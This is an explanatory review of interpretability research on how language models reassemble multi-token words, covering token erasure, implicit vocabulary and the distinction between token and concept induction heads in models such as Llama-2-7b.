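# Implicit vocabulary and token and concept induction: Sheridan Feucht and David Bau's work on how language models handle words

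## Why models must reassemble words from tokens

Large language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed list of whole words, pieces of words and symbols. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words are split into several. For example, Llama-2-7b, a model Meta released in 2023, processes "northeastern" as four tokens, `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`, where the underscore stands for a space. None of these tokens means north or east, but the model still processes the word much as it does any other. Sheridan Feucht, a doctoral student at Northeastern University in Boston, their adviser David Bau, and several colleagues have studied how models get from such pieces to words in a series of papers.

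The meaning of "Northeastern" is easy to work out from north, east and an ending. But the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, ignores those parts. Most developers build it with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the list of tokens reaches the size they want. The splits therefore depend on frequency rather than meaning. Llama-2-7b has about 32,000 tokens, and the later Llama-3-8b has about 128,000. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that "Hawaii" is two tokens with a capital H and four without. "Patrolling" becomes `pat` and `rolling`, which is misleading because both are English words unrelated to its meaning.

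The meaning of "patrolling" must therefore be stored somewhere as a unit, just as a learner of English has to memorize "break a leg". Linguists call such units lexical items, which include words, names such as "Neil Young" and fixed phrases. Feucht and colleagues hypothesize that a model develops an implicit vocabulary during training, a set of lexical items that it learns to recognize from sequences of tokens. A longer token list would reduce the problem, but Feucht (2026) notes in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* that even a tokenizer with every possible word would split concepts that span several words, such as "New York City".

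### Layers, hidden states and attention heads

A model such as Llama-2-7b first replaces each token with a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers, and then passes the vectors through 32 layers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Each layer changes it in two ways. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network (MLP) then works on each position by itself. Both add their output to what is already there:

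new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final position to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), showed how to study where an attention head gets information separately from what information it moves. At position t, the head gives every position s up to t a weight A(t, s), which determines where information comes from. It then adds to position t the weighted sum of the vectors O·V·h(s), where h(s) is the hidden state at s and V and O are learned matrices. The product OV determines what the head carries over, regardless of the weights.

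Information in these models flows only forward through the text. At `_n`, the model has no access to the rest of "northeastern". If it forms a single representation of the word, the earliest place it can do so using all four tokens is the last one, `astern`. Researchers use the term detokenization for the process of turning a sequence of tokens into one representation of a word or name.

Models usually reassemble words successfully. Feucht and colleagues note that odd tokenizations have few visible effects on performance unless a test targets them directly. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that are normally single tokens in Llama-2-7b into two pieces. After `ad` and `vanced`, the model predicted much the same continuations as after the intact "advanced", such as "technology". After `advance` and `d`, however, it predicted `raft` and `iet`, as if the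 `d` had begun a new word, "draft" or "diet". They also compared the hidden state at the end of each split word, near the top of the model, with the hidden state of the whole word. In the fifth of cases where the two were most alike, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the fifth where they were least alike.

### Probes, patching and ablation

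A hidden state is a long row of unlabeled numbers. The simplest tool for finding out what it contains is a linear probe, a classifier that researchers train to read one kind of information from hidden states. In the work on token erasure, researchers use a probe to predict the preceding token from the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars". The probe is a single linear map from the hidden state's 4,096 numbers to a score for each token in the vocabulary. It is kept simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer instead of reading it from the hidden state.

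Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019 and caution that researchers still need to ask what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. A probe shows that someone can read information out of a hidden state, but the model may not use that information. A probe's failure shows only that this kind of classifier did not recover the information, which may still be present. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) addressed the first problem in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a study of how a Llama model adds months and weekdays. They edited hidden states along the directions their probes had found and checked that the model's answers changed.

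Activation patching is one such intervention. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves a component's output, and inserts it at the matching place while the model runs on another prompt. For example, Busigin and Pinter saved an attention output from the second layer of Llama-2-7b while the model read "poor" as `po` and `or`. When they inserted it while the model read "error" as `err` and `or`, the hidden state near the top of the model resembled that of "poor".

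Ablation means disabling a component to see what the model can no longer do. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) replace each chosen attention head's output with its average over 1,024 random documents, then test whether the model can still do tasks such as translating a list of French words. This removes information specific to the prompt while keeping the head's output in a normal range.

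Patching and ablation both show what a component causes, which a probe cannot do. A successful patch shows that the component's output is enough to produce an effect in the new prompt. An ablation shows whether the model needs the component, but it can mislead when two sets of heads can each do the same job, because disabling either one may change nothing.

### How a token induction head copies

One of the best-known mechanisms built from attention heads copies text. Elhage and colleagues described it in small two-layer models in 2021, and Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied it in large ones in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If A was followed by B earlier in a text, the mechanism makes B the likely next token when A appears again.

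Suppose a text mentions a waxwing, which the tokenizer splits into `w`, `ax` and `wing`, and some sentences later reaches `w` again. At every position, a previous-token head in an early layer attends one position back and adds a record of that token to the current hidden state. The hidden state at the first `ax` therefore records that `w` came before it. At the second `w`, a token induction head in a later layer attends to the first `ax`, because the token recorded there matches the current one. The head then copies the identity of `ax` to the current position, which raises the probability of `ax` as the next token. After `ax`, the same steps produce `wing`.

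*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the mechanism needs two layers because the first `ax` and the second `w` start out with nothing in common. The later head can match them only by using information that the earlier head adds.

Researchers usually find induction heads by giving a model a string of random tokens twice. The model can predict the second half only by copying the first, so they look for heads that consistently attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Olsson and colleagues also made the broader and more contentious claim that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, meaning a model's ability to do a task from examples or instructions in the prompt without further training.

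Copying "waxwing" this way takes three steps, none of which requires any information about birds, so the method works well on nonsense strings. It doesn't help with translation, where a model may have to get from the four tokens of a French phrase for potatoes to the English `pot` and `atoes`, with no earlier `pot` to match. The 2025 dual-route paper reports a separate kind of head for this, the concept induction head, which copies the meaning of a whole word.

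### Earlier evidence about the last token

By 2024 there were already good reasons to look at the ends of words and names. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to study where a model keeps the information it needs to complete a sentence about, for example, the Space Needle. Their results pointed to the subject's last token, the `le` of "Needle". In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues found evidence that information about an entity collects at its last token in the early layers, a stage they named subject enrichment.

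Feucht and colleagues connect this to the forward flow of information. When a model reads "Space", it cannot yet associate it with Seattle, because the next word might be "Jam" or "Station". They add that there are exceptions. After `_The`, `_E` and `iff`, there is little doubt what comes next, so a model may recognize the Eiffel Tower before the name is complete.

Other researchers looked at single neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues found neurons in early layers that fire on the last tokens of multi-token words, famous names, compound words and LaTeX typesetting commands. In late layers, they found neurons that seemed to do the reverse, converting a word back into tokens. For example, such a neuron might fire on `_st` and promote `rag` as the next token in "straggler". Their models were designed to make neurons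 easier to interpret, which leaves some doubt about how far the result applies to other models. But in 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported similar neurons in Pythia, a family of ordinary language models. These neurons fired on expressions such as "Bloomington" and "apple developer", though a single neuron responded to several unrelated expressions.

The last token of a name seemed to gather facts about the thing named, and some early neurons responded to the ends of words, but it was unclear what happened to the tokens themselves at those positions. Feucht and colleagues expected the hidden state at "Wars" to hold some record of "Star", but when they tested this with probes, they found the opposite.

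### The papers

That result is called token erasure. At the end of a multi-token word or name, probes become less able to recover the current and preceding tokens in early layers. Feucht, David Atkinson, Byron Wallace and Bau presented it at EMNLP 2024, a natural language processing conference. Bau's list of publications also includes a workshop paper from the same conference, *Inducing Induction in Llama via Linear Probe Interventions*, by Feucht, Wallace and Bau.

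The dual-route paper, by Feucht, Eric Todd, Wallace and Bau, followed at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in 2025. Later that year, Feucht, Wallace and Bau presented *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* at a NeurIPS workshop on mechanistic interpretability. They used the weights of concept induction heads to get correct answers more often for sums such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing.

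Kerem Şahin, then a master's student at Northeastern, led the fourth paper, with Feucht, Bau and four others. It first appeared on 7 November 2025 as *In-Context Learning Without Copying*. The revised version, more cautiously titled *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), was accepted at EMNLP 2026. It reports that models given much less incentive to copy tokens during training still learn tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt.

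Feucht's May 2026 paper on months and weekdays came out of a stay at the interpretability company Goodfire, and Bau was not involved. As of November 2026, Bau's publication list includes no joint paper with Feucht on words and tokens after the training study.

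## Token erasure and the implicit vocabulary

If a model has an implicit vocabulary of lexical items (words, names and phrases that work as single units of meaning), researchers have to infer it from what happens inside the model at the end of an item, because they can't read it directly from the model as a list.

### What the probes recovered

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token (offset 0), the three tokens before it (−1, −2 and −3) and the next one (+1). They trained a separate probe for each of these five targets at every layer, as well as on the token embeddings and the model's final output, for a total of 170 probes per model. They trained the probes on a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text and code.

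The first test used CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". To limit the test to names each model had learned, the researchers kept only the prompts it completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. At the last token of the name, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. It did not fall this way at other positions in the same prompts.

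When a name is a single token, the preceding token lies outside the name, and the probes recovered it almost every time. The drop appeared with names of two or three tokens. Erasure therefore requires the token to complete a longer sequence, not just to be the subject of the sentence.

To test multi-token words, the researchers took 500 Wikipedia articles, about 256,000 tokens, and treated any text between two spaces as a word. The last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words showed the same pattern in Llama-2-7b. This test is rough because splitting at spaces leaves punctuation attached, so "together," counts as a two-token word. But the pattern also appeared at the ends of 36,723 names that spaCy, a standard language-processing program, found in Wikipedia text.

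The probes might also do badly on names because the Pile sample they were trained on contained few of them. Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this for Llama-2-7b. First, probes unfamiliar with the tokens in names should also do badly on first and middle tokens, which showed no comparable drop. (One passage in the paper describes a weaker drop at those positions and another describes none.) Second, the median number of times a test sequence occurred in the probes' training text was zero, both for names and for other sequences, and erasure remained after the researchers removed the few non-name sequences that were common there.

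These checks address familiarity, but the same probe is used at every position in a text. If a model stores "Star" at "Wars" along a different direction from the one it uses elsewhere, the probe will miss it. Training a second set of probes only on the last tokens of words and names would test this.

### Scoring sequences by erasure

Feucht and colleagues next turned the pattern into a search tool. For a position t and an offset i, let δ(t, i) be the probability that the layer-1 probe gives to the correct token at t + i, minus the probability that the layer-9 probe gives to it. A large δ means that the token became much harder to recover. A sequence of n tokens from position p to position q then has the erasure score

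ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ w(t, i) · δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

where the sum runs over every t from p to q and over i = −2 and −1. The weight w is −1 if t + i lies before p, and +1 otherwise. The score thus rises when the sequence's own tokens become hard to recover and falls when the tokens before it do.

Take "Star Wars" in the sentence "I saw Star Wars", with invented values for δ:

| Hidden state at | Token to recover | Inside the sequence? | δ (invented) | Contribution |
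|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | Wars | yes | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Wars | Star | yes | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Wars | saw | no | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Star | saw | no | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Star | I | no | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The contributions add up to 1.45, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.29. The penalty keeps fragments from scoring well. For example, Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "Calgary" into `_Cal`, `g` and `ary`. If `_Cal` becomes hard to recover at `g`, that raises the score of the whole name and lowers the score of the fragment `g` + `ary`.

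The formula also limits how much erasure alone can raise a score. A two-token sequence has only two positive terms out of five, so it can score above 0.4 only if some of the outside terms are negative, meaning that the text before the sequence became easier to recover between layers 1 and 9. Yet in the published list for the Pile, the two-token "storm" scores 0.72, and nine of the ten highest-scoring sequences exceed the limit for their length. If this formula produced the list, a top score reflects a contrast between the sequence and the text before it, not just erasure within the sequence.

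To divide a document into segments, the algorithm scores every possible sequence of tokens, including single tokens, and sorts them by score. It then works down the list from the highest score, keeping each sequence that does not overlap with one it has already kept, until the segments cover the whole text. In a passage about the pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring multi-token segments were "dramatic" (0.58), "twists" (0.56) and "low bass" (0.42), and the lowest was ", and fast whole" (0.02).

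### The word lists

Running this on 500 documents and keeping the multi-token sequences that appeared more than once gave a candidate vocabulary for each model.

| | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences found in Wikipedia | 1,808 | 892 |
| Share that are multi-token words or names, Wikipedia | 44.9% | 5% |
| The same share for Pile text | 29.7% | 3% |
| Share of all multi-token words in Wikipedia that the method found | 1.6% | 0.1% |
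| Examples | "intermittently", "North Dakota", "enn State" | "Pittsburgh", "by per capita income", "an unincorpor" |

For Llama-2-7b, the 44.9% consists of 30.6% words and 14.3% names. The method finds very little of what it should, and how much it finds depends heavily on the endpoint layer. The researchers chose layer 9 by looking at the probe results. With layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead, the share of multi-token words recovered falls from 1.6% to 0.3% or less.

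Feucht and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their tokenizers. Llama-3-8b has four times as many tokens, so more words are already single tokens, and the sequences left for it to learn are longer, such as stock phrases, pieces of code and "gold medalists". That may explain why the list contains phrases, but not why the words are missing. They tested Llama-3-8b on 91,935 multi-token words from Wikipedia, more than for Llama-2-7b, and the probes show erasure at the ends of those too. A score that tracked erasure well should have picked up more than one in a thousand of them. In an article about a Paralympic swimmer, the highest-scoring sequence for Llama-2-7b was "Australian Institute". For Llama-3-8b it was a full stop followed by "After the Games she commented" and an opening quotation mark, which is hard to see as a unit of meaning.

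The probes may be part of the problem. A sample of 428,000 tokens provides about 13 examples for each token in Llama-2-7b's token vocabulary but only about 3 for each in Llama-3-8b's, and the score depends on the exact probabilities that the probes assign. The paper does not settle the matter, which Feucht and colleagues acknowledge is difficult because no one has a correct list of a model's lexical items to compare with. Ordinary words and names are only a stand-in for that list, so a strange entry could be a real unit for the model or a mistake of the method.

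### Whether the erased information is gone

Despite the name "erasure", the model cannot literally discard the tokens, according to a proof by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Under standard assumptions about a transformer's design and training, two different texts almost surely never produce exactly the same hidden state at their last position, so the state at "Wars" still depends on whether "Star" came before it. The researchers also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two texts with the same state. However, their method for reconstructing a text needs the hidden states at every position, and the proof does not show that later layers can use every difference, so the trace of "Star" might be too faint or tangled to matter.

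Work on newer models suggests that some of the token information that seems to be lost has only changed form. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify the current token in several models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. Earlier positions have no access to the current token, so apart from what a model can guess from context, the later layers can only have got the token's identity from the hidden state at the same position. Some of the information that could not be decoded in the middle layers must therefore still have been there.

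Rizwan and colleagues pooled all tokens, so their study is not evidence for or against erasure at the ends of words. It does show that declining accuracy is normal, and Feucht and colleagues likewise found a gentler decline on ordinary Pile text. A drop alone is therefore weak evidence about words, and the finding that needs explaining is the gap between the ends of lexical items and other positions.

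A probe can also miss something that the model can work out. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in *Character Information in Language Models*. Their probes on a word's own tokens predicted its length no better than a baseline that used only the set of letters in the word. When the prompt gave three worked examples and asked for the length, a probe at the position where the model was about to answer beat the baseline by 38 percentage points on average. The models must have got the length from something at the word's tokens that the probes there had not detected. The last token also retains information about spelling. In their 2025 workshop paper, Feucht and colleagues used a matrix built from the weights of token induction heads to extract the written form of words from last-token states, which helped with changes such as "code" to "coding".

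### Finding the whole word at the last token

Token erasure shows that information about individual tokens disappears. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Kaplan, Oren and colleagues looked for what replaces it. They first tested whether Llama-2-7b distinguishes words from nonwords. They took 10,000 real words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier that compared last-token states could barely tell the two groups apart in the first layers, but reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. On the second-to-last token of longer words, its accuracy was only 61%, so the difference depended on the word being complete.

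They then split words that are normally single tokens, such as "cats" (into `ca` and `ts`), and checked which entry in the model's token list was closest to the last token's hidden state. At layer 15, it was the original word more than 80% of the time, and about 40% of the time when the word contained a typing error, such as two swapped letters. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no entry to compare with, so for those the researchers inserted the last token's hidden state into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the correct word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with states from every layer, which may mean that its implicit vocabulary does not include them.

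A model could also repeat a three-token word if the hidden state simply held the three tokens separately, so repetition is not conclusive. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with random three-token sequences as a control. They gave models the hidden state at the last token of a name, together with a trained vector that prompted the model to write the name out. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with at most 9% of the random sequences. How often a name occurred in training text mattered more than how many tokens it had.

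This result makes erasure easier to understand. If the last token carries the identity of a known name, the model can use it to spell out the name without keeping a copy of each token. The tokens would then be hard to read with a linear probe at a position from which the model can still reproduce them. This connection is an inference, because Morand and colleagues used Pythia and Phi models, while Feucht and colleagues found erasure in Llama models. But it is what we would expect if models have an implicit vocabulary, and a model that merely packed recent tokens together should have done much better on the random sequences.

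There is also evidence that models need the assembled word. Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and asked Llama-2-7b for the capitals, which it got right 88% of the time. When they removed the few feed-forward outputs that carried the country's name, accuracy fell to 41%, compared with 74% when they removed the same number of outputs at random. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models questions spelled out one character at a time. Gemma 2 rebuilt about 96% of the normal tokens in its hidden states, while Qwen2.5 rebuilt just over half. Removing the rebuilt tokens from the early layers onwards made the models' answers much worse, but removing them only in later layers had little effect, presumably because the models had already used them.

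None of this shows that erasure helps to form words. Testing that would require preventing the erasure and seeing whether the word still formed, which neither Kaplan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues did. Busigin and Pinter cite erasure as complementary evidence but do not test it either. Their results on timing suggest that it may be a by-product. When they split single-token words in two, Llama-2-7b had mostly reassembled them by layer 2. When they split words into six pieces, it had done so by layer 6. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, also found signs of this process in the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer. Yet Feucht and colleagues place the loss of token information around layer 10. If words that are always split form as quickly, much of the erasure happens after the word has formed. Busigin and Pinter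 could not check whether they do, because their method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison.

### How literally to take "vocabulary"

The evidence supports learned recognition of particular words and names better than it supports a dictionary-like list of entries, each of which a model either finds or does not. Busigin and Pinter gradually strengthened the output of the feed-forward network in layer 1 at the end of a split word, and the hidden state moved smoothly towards that of the whole word. If the network looked words up, the right word should have appeared suddenly once the signal was strong enough. Kaplan and colleagues likewise describe a "soft" lexicon, in which a model combines several vectors to represent a word and may store the same word in more than one layer.

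A word's tokens still influence a model after it has formed the word. In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (2025), Haslett gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 sets of five words in 12 European languages and asked which word was unlike the others. All five had the same grammatical ending, but in some sets the tokenizer had split one word differently. "Whimpering", for example, ended in the token `pering`, while "fermenting" ended in `ing`. Random guessing would pick the differently split word 20% of the time. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose it 34% of the time and Llama 3.1 26%. The models also rated Chinese characters as closer in meaning when they began with the same token, even after Haslett accounted for how similarly people use the characters.

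Haslett observed only the models' answers, and a model answering such a question can attend to every token of a word, not just the last. The results are therefore compatible with erasure at the last token. But they are evidence against the stronger idea that a model, once it has recognized a word, treats it the same regardless of how the tokenizer split it.

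## Copying tokens and copying concepts

In the dual-route paper, Feucht and colleagues propose that language models copy text in two ways, using token induction heads for single tokens and concept induction heads for the meanings of whole words and names. Similarly, a person copying a sentence by hand can go letter by letter, which works for any string of characters, or can read a word they know, such as "windowpane", and write it down without checking each letter.

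The idea comes from the psychology of reading. According to the dual-route model of reading aloud, readers can either convert letters into speech sounds by rule, which also works for unfamiliar words, or recognize a known word as a unit and retrieve its meaning and pronunciation. Feucht and colleagues cite evidence from people with brain injuries. In 1966, John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient who read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". People with this condition, deep dyslexia, can still retrieve a word's meaning but not reliably its sound or spelling. In 1973, Marshall and Newcombe described the opposite condition, surface dyslexia, in which people can't read a word without first sounding it out. If each ability can fail while the other survives, a single route is unlikely to explain both.

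The analogy between human reading and language models is loose. Tokens take the place of letters, but a token is often a whole word, and a token induction head copies the token it finds without any step like converting letters into sounds. Researchers also choose which heads to remove based on what those heads do, while brain injuries are not selective in this way. The analogy suggests a good experiment, disabling each route to see which abilities remain, but findings from patients with dyslexia are not evidence about how a model works.

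### Finding the heads

To find the heads, the researchers used activation patching with pairs of prompts. Here is a pair for "waxwing", with `foo` and `bar` standing in for a run of random tokens and a line break between the two halves:

| Prompt | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | `foo` `bar` `w` `ax` `wing` | `foo` `bar` `w` |
| Corrupted | `lamp` `of` `ten` `ish` `red` | `foo` `bar` `w` |

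In the clean prompt, the model can predict `ax` after the final `w` by copying from the first half. In the corrupted prompt, it has nothing to copy from. The researchers save one head's output at the second `bar` of the clean prompt and insert it at the `bar` of the corrupted one. They then look one position further on, after `w`, to see whether `ax` has become more likely:

concept copying score = average of [P(`ax`) with the patch − P(`ax`) without it]

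The average runs over 1,024 names from CounterFact, such as "Paul Chambers", with the second token of each name in the role of `ax`.

The researchers look one position ahead because the next token to copy at `bar` is `w`. A head that copies only the next token would carry `w` and nothing about `ax`. If a head's output makes `ax` more likely one step later, it must have carried something about the rest of the word. For the token copying score, the researchers replace the name with random tokens and measure how much the probability of the first one rises at the patched position.

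A head could also pass this test by carrying several tokens as a list, without treating them as a word. The researchers therefore also measured the effect on the second random token. In all four models they studied, the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect on the second token of a name. So some heads carry more information about a known name than about a sequence of random tokens.

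This control doesn't show that they carry the whole name. Weak information that the word names a bird might be enough to make `ax` more likely after `w`, because the model has learned the word "waxwing". No such information could help it complete a random sequence. The score also tests only the second token, even when a name has more than two.

The scores are tiny, even for the strongest heads. In Llama-2-7b, which has 1,024 attention heads, the top concept head (head 1 in layer 14) scores 0.0011, a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point and roughly ten times the score of the runner-up. The scores are probably small partly because the researchers patch a single head, whose output at `bar` can affect the prediction after `w` only if heads in later layers bring it forward. In a January 2026 talk, Feucht said the concept heads seem to work together, which would also make each one look weak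 alone. The scores are therefore useful for ranking heads, but they can't establish that the heads matter to what the model does.

### Where the heads attend

If concept heads copy whole words, they should attend to a word's last token, where the model has assembled the word. Suppose a model has read "the false azure in the windowpane", with the final word split into `window`, `p` and `ane`, and then reads "the false azure in the" again. Llama-2-7b's top token heads attend to `window`, the next token to copy, while its top concept heads attend to `ane`.

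To measure this across many names, Feucht and colleagues had to correct for attention that carries almost nothing. A head with nothing useful to copy tends to attend to certain tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) found that 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, goes to tokens of this kind. Feucht and colleagues therefore multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it would carry over, then rescaled the results to add up to one.

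Across the heads of Llama-2-7b, the token copying score correlates with attention to the next token at r = 0.63, and the concept copying score correlates with attention to the last token of a name at r = 0.44. Both relationships hold in the other three models. The second correlation is moderate, with attention to the last token accounting for about a fifth of the variation in concept copying scores. One reason it isn't higher may be that a model can predict a word before its last token. After `window` and `p`, "windowpane" is already likely, so a concept head may spread its attention over the word.

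The top concept heads cluster in the early-middle layers, while the top token heads are more scattered and more common in late layers. This would make sense if turning a copied meaning into tokens takes more layers.

### Removing each kind of head

The main evidence for two routes comes from ablation. Feucht and colleagues gave models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list with the first nine answers filled in. In the translation task, the first list might end with "saumons", and the model has to complete the second with "salmon". They drew words from five languages and made similar lists for synonyms, antonyms and capitalization. In two other tasks, the second list repeated the first exactly, using either English words or random tokens. They ran 1,024 prompts per task and scored only the first token of the answer, excluding word pairs that begin with the same token so that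 a model couldn't get credit by copying.

They then removed the highest-ranked heads of one kind, in growing numbers. The results for Llama-2-7b were the clearest:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
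| Capitalizing English words | Little change | Little change |

In the first two rows, as in the evidence from dyslexia, each ability fails while the other survives. Feucht and colleagues explain the third row by saying that either kind of head can copy an English word, so the model can lose one kind and rely on the other. Removing both kinds at once and checking whether English copying fails would test this more directly.

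Removing heads can harm a task for reasons unrelated to what those heads normally do. Huang (2026) examined this problem in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, using GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model than Llama-2-7b. Removing the five heads that mattered most for copying did far more damage than removing five random ones. But Huang could not reliably show that it harmed copying more than arithmetic, and concludes that researchers need random heads from the same layers for comparison. The April 2025 preprint of the dual-route paper instead compares token heads with concept heads. For Llama-2-7b, that is a fairly good substitute, because translation should have suffered too if removing token heads damaged the model in general.

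Huang also warns that when a model copies as well as GPT-2 small, which was correct 99.5% of the time, the probability it gives the correct answer can fall a good deal before its top answer changes. Llama-2-7b also copies English easily, so removing either set of heads could do real damage without changing its accuracy. The probabilities of the correct answers would show that damage.

### Paraphrasing in place of copying

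Removing Llama-2-7b's top 32 token heads makes it paraphrase text that it would otherwise repeat exactly. Feucht and colleagues showed it a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* twice and let it continue. The intact model repeated the sentence, while the altered one left out "not without pleasure", changed "in many cases" to "many times", and moved "fiery orb", but kept the unusual word "opalescent". Llama-3-8b similarly rewrote a four-line Python loop as a single line that does the same thing.

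Feucht and colleagues compare this to giving the model deep dyslexia, though they note that most of the changes affect phrases. Swaps of one word for another, like "parrot" for CANARY, are less common. The other outputs are more mixed than the best examples. Llama-2-7b's version of the Python loop does not do the same thing as the original. When the text was a list of words, Llama-3-8b repeated every word and left out only the numbers, while OLMo-2-7b, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, copied none of the words. Pythia-6.9b continued the Nabokov sentence with a claim, absent from the original, to be "in agreement" with the comments. The researchers settled on removing 32 heads because removing more can stop a model from copying at all, but for Pythia they had to go down to 16 to get a close copy. These are individual outputs, so they don't show how often a model keeps the meaning when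 it loses the wording.

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in another model, Qwen3-8B. They gave it short prompts that mention a person's name and then ask for it. They stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the position where the model answers attend to it as usual. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". In those cases, it had kept track of who the person was but could not reproduce the name as written.

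In two of the five types of prompt, many answers were wrong. When asked which of several items, including "Nobel", was a person's name, the model answered "Mouse". In such prompts, the answer position no longer attended strongly to the name, and when the researchers restored that attention, almost all answers referred to the right person again. He and colleagues conclude that copying a name exactly and retrieving the person it refers to require different computations. Because they did not test individual heads, their results don't show whether concept induction heads produced "George".

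### How separate the routes are

Feucht and colleagues describe the two routes as independent. In three of the four models, heads with high token copying scores tend to have low concept copying scores, and in Llama-3-8b the two scores are unrelated. But most heads do little copying of either kind, so a correlation across all heads is weak evidence about the few that copy a lot. Some of those few copy both tokens and concepts. Llama-2-7b's third-ranked token head also attends considerably to the last tokens of words, and some of the model's concept heads attend to the next token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may just copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word.

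Heads are unlikely to be much more specialized than this. Oskin sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve kinds, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier occurrence of the current one, as the model processed novels. Only one head devoted almost all its attention to one kind. For the median head, the most common kind made up just 23% of its attention, excluding the tokens that heads attend to by default. These figures don't measure what a head contributes to an answer, and Oskin had no category for the ends of words. Still, "token head" and "concept head" are best read as names for the heads that rank highest at copying tokens or concepts.

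Single-token words are another difficulty, because the next token is also the word's last token. When Feucht and colleagues repeated the Llama-2-7b ablations with word length held constant, removing concept heads harmed the translation of single-token French words less than the translation of longer ones. The token and concept routes could still be distinguished, but less clearly, and token heads may be able to help translate single-token words.

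The other models deviate in different ways. In Llama-3-8b, capitalizing words seems to draw on both kinds of head. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also harms the copying of random tokens, which it should not do if only token heads handle them. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also harms translation, synonyms and antonyms, so it is harder to rule out general damage to the model. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two mechanisms may be partly fused because Pythia saw only 0.3 trillion tokens in training, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. But in all four models, removing concept heads did much more harm to tasks about meaning than to tasks about form. The evidence for a route that handles meaning is therefore more consistent than the evidence that removing token heads leaves that route intact.

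### Tests on other tasks

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same two routes in a different task. Their texts introduce a technician as "he" and then a customer as "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun when the technician comes up again. They reasoned that concept heads should retrieve the technician together with "he", while token heads should repeat the most recent pronoun, "she". They identified each kind of head by patching, removed the heads in rank order, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of random heads.

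A few concept heads made a large difference in some models. Removing 11 of them cut accuracy from 94% to 16% in OLMo-2-1B and from 80% to 16% in OLMo-2-7B, whereas removing 11 random heads lowered accuracy by 7 points in the first model and not at all in the second. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing concept heads lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones. The token route was spread across more heads. It took the removal of 72 token heads to lower OLMo-2-1B's accuracy by 36 points, and removing 72 random heads lowered it by 22. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the top token head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%.

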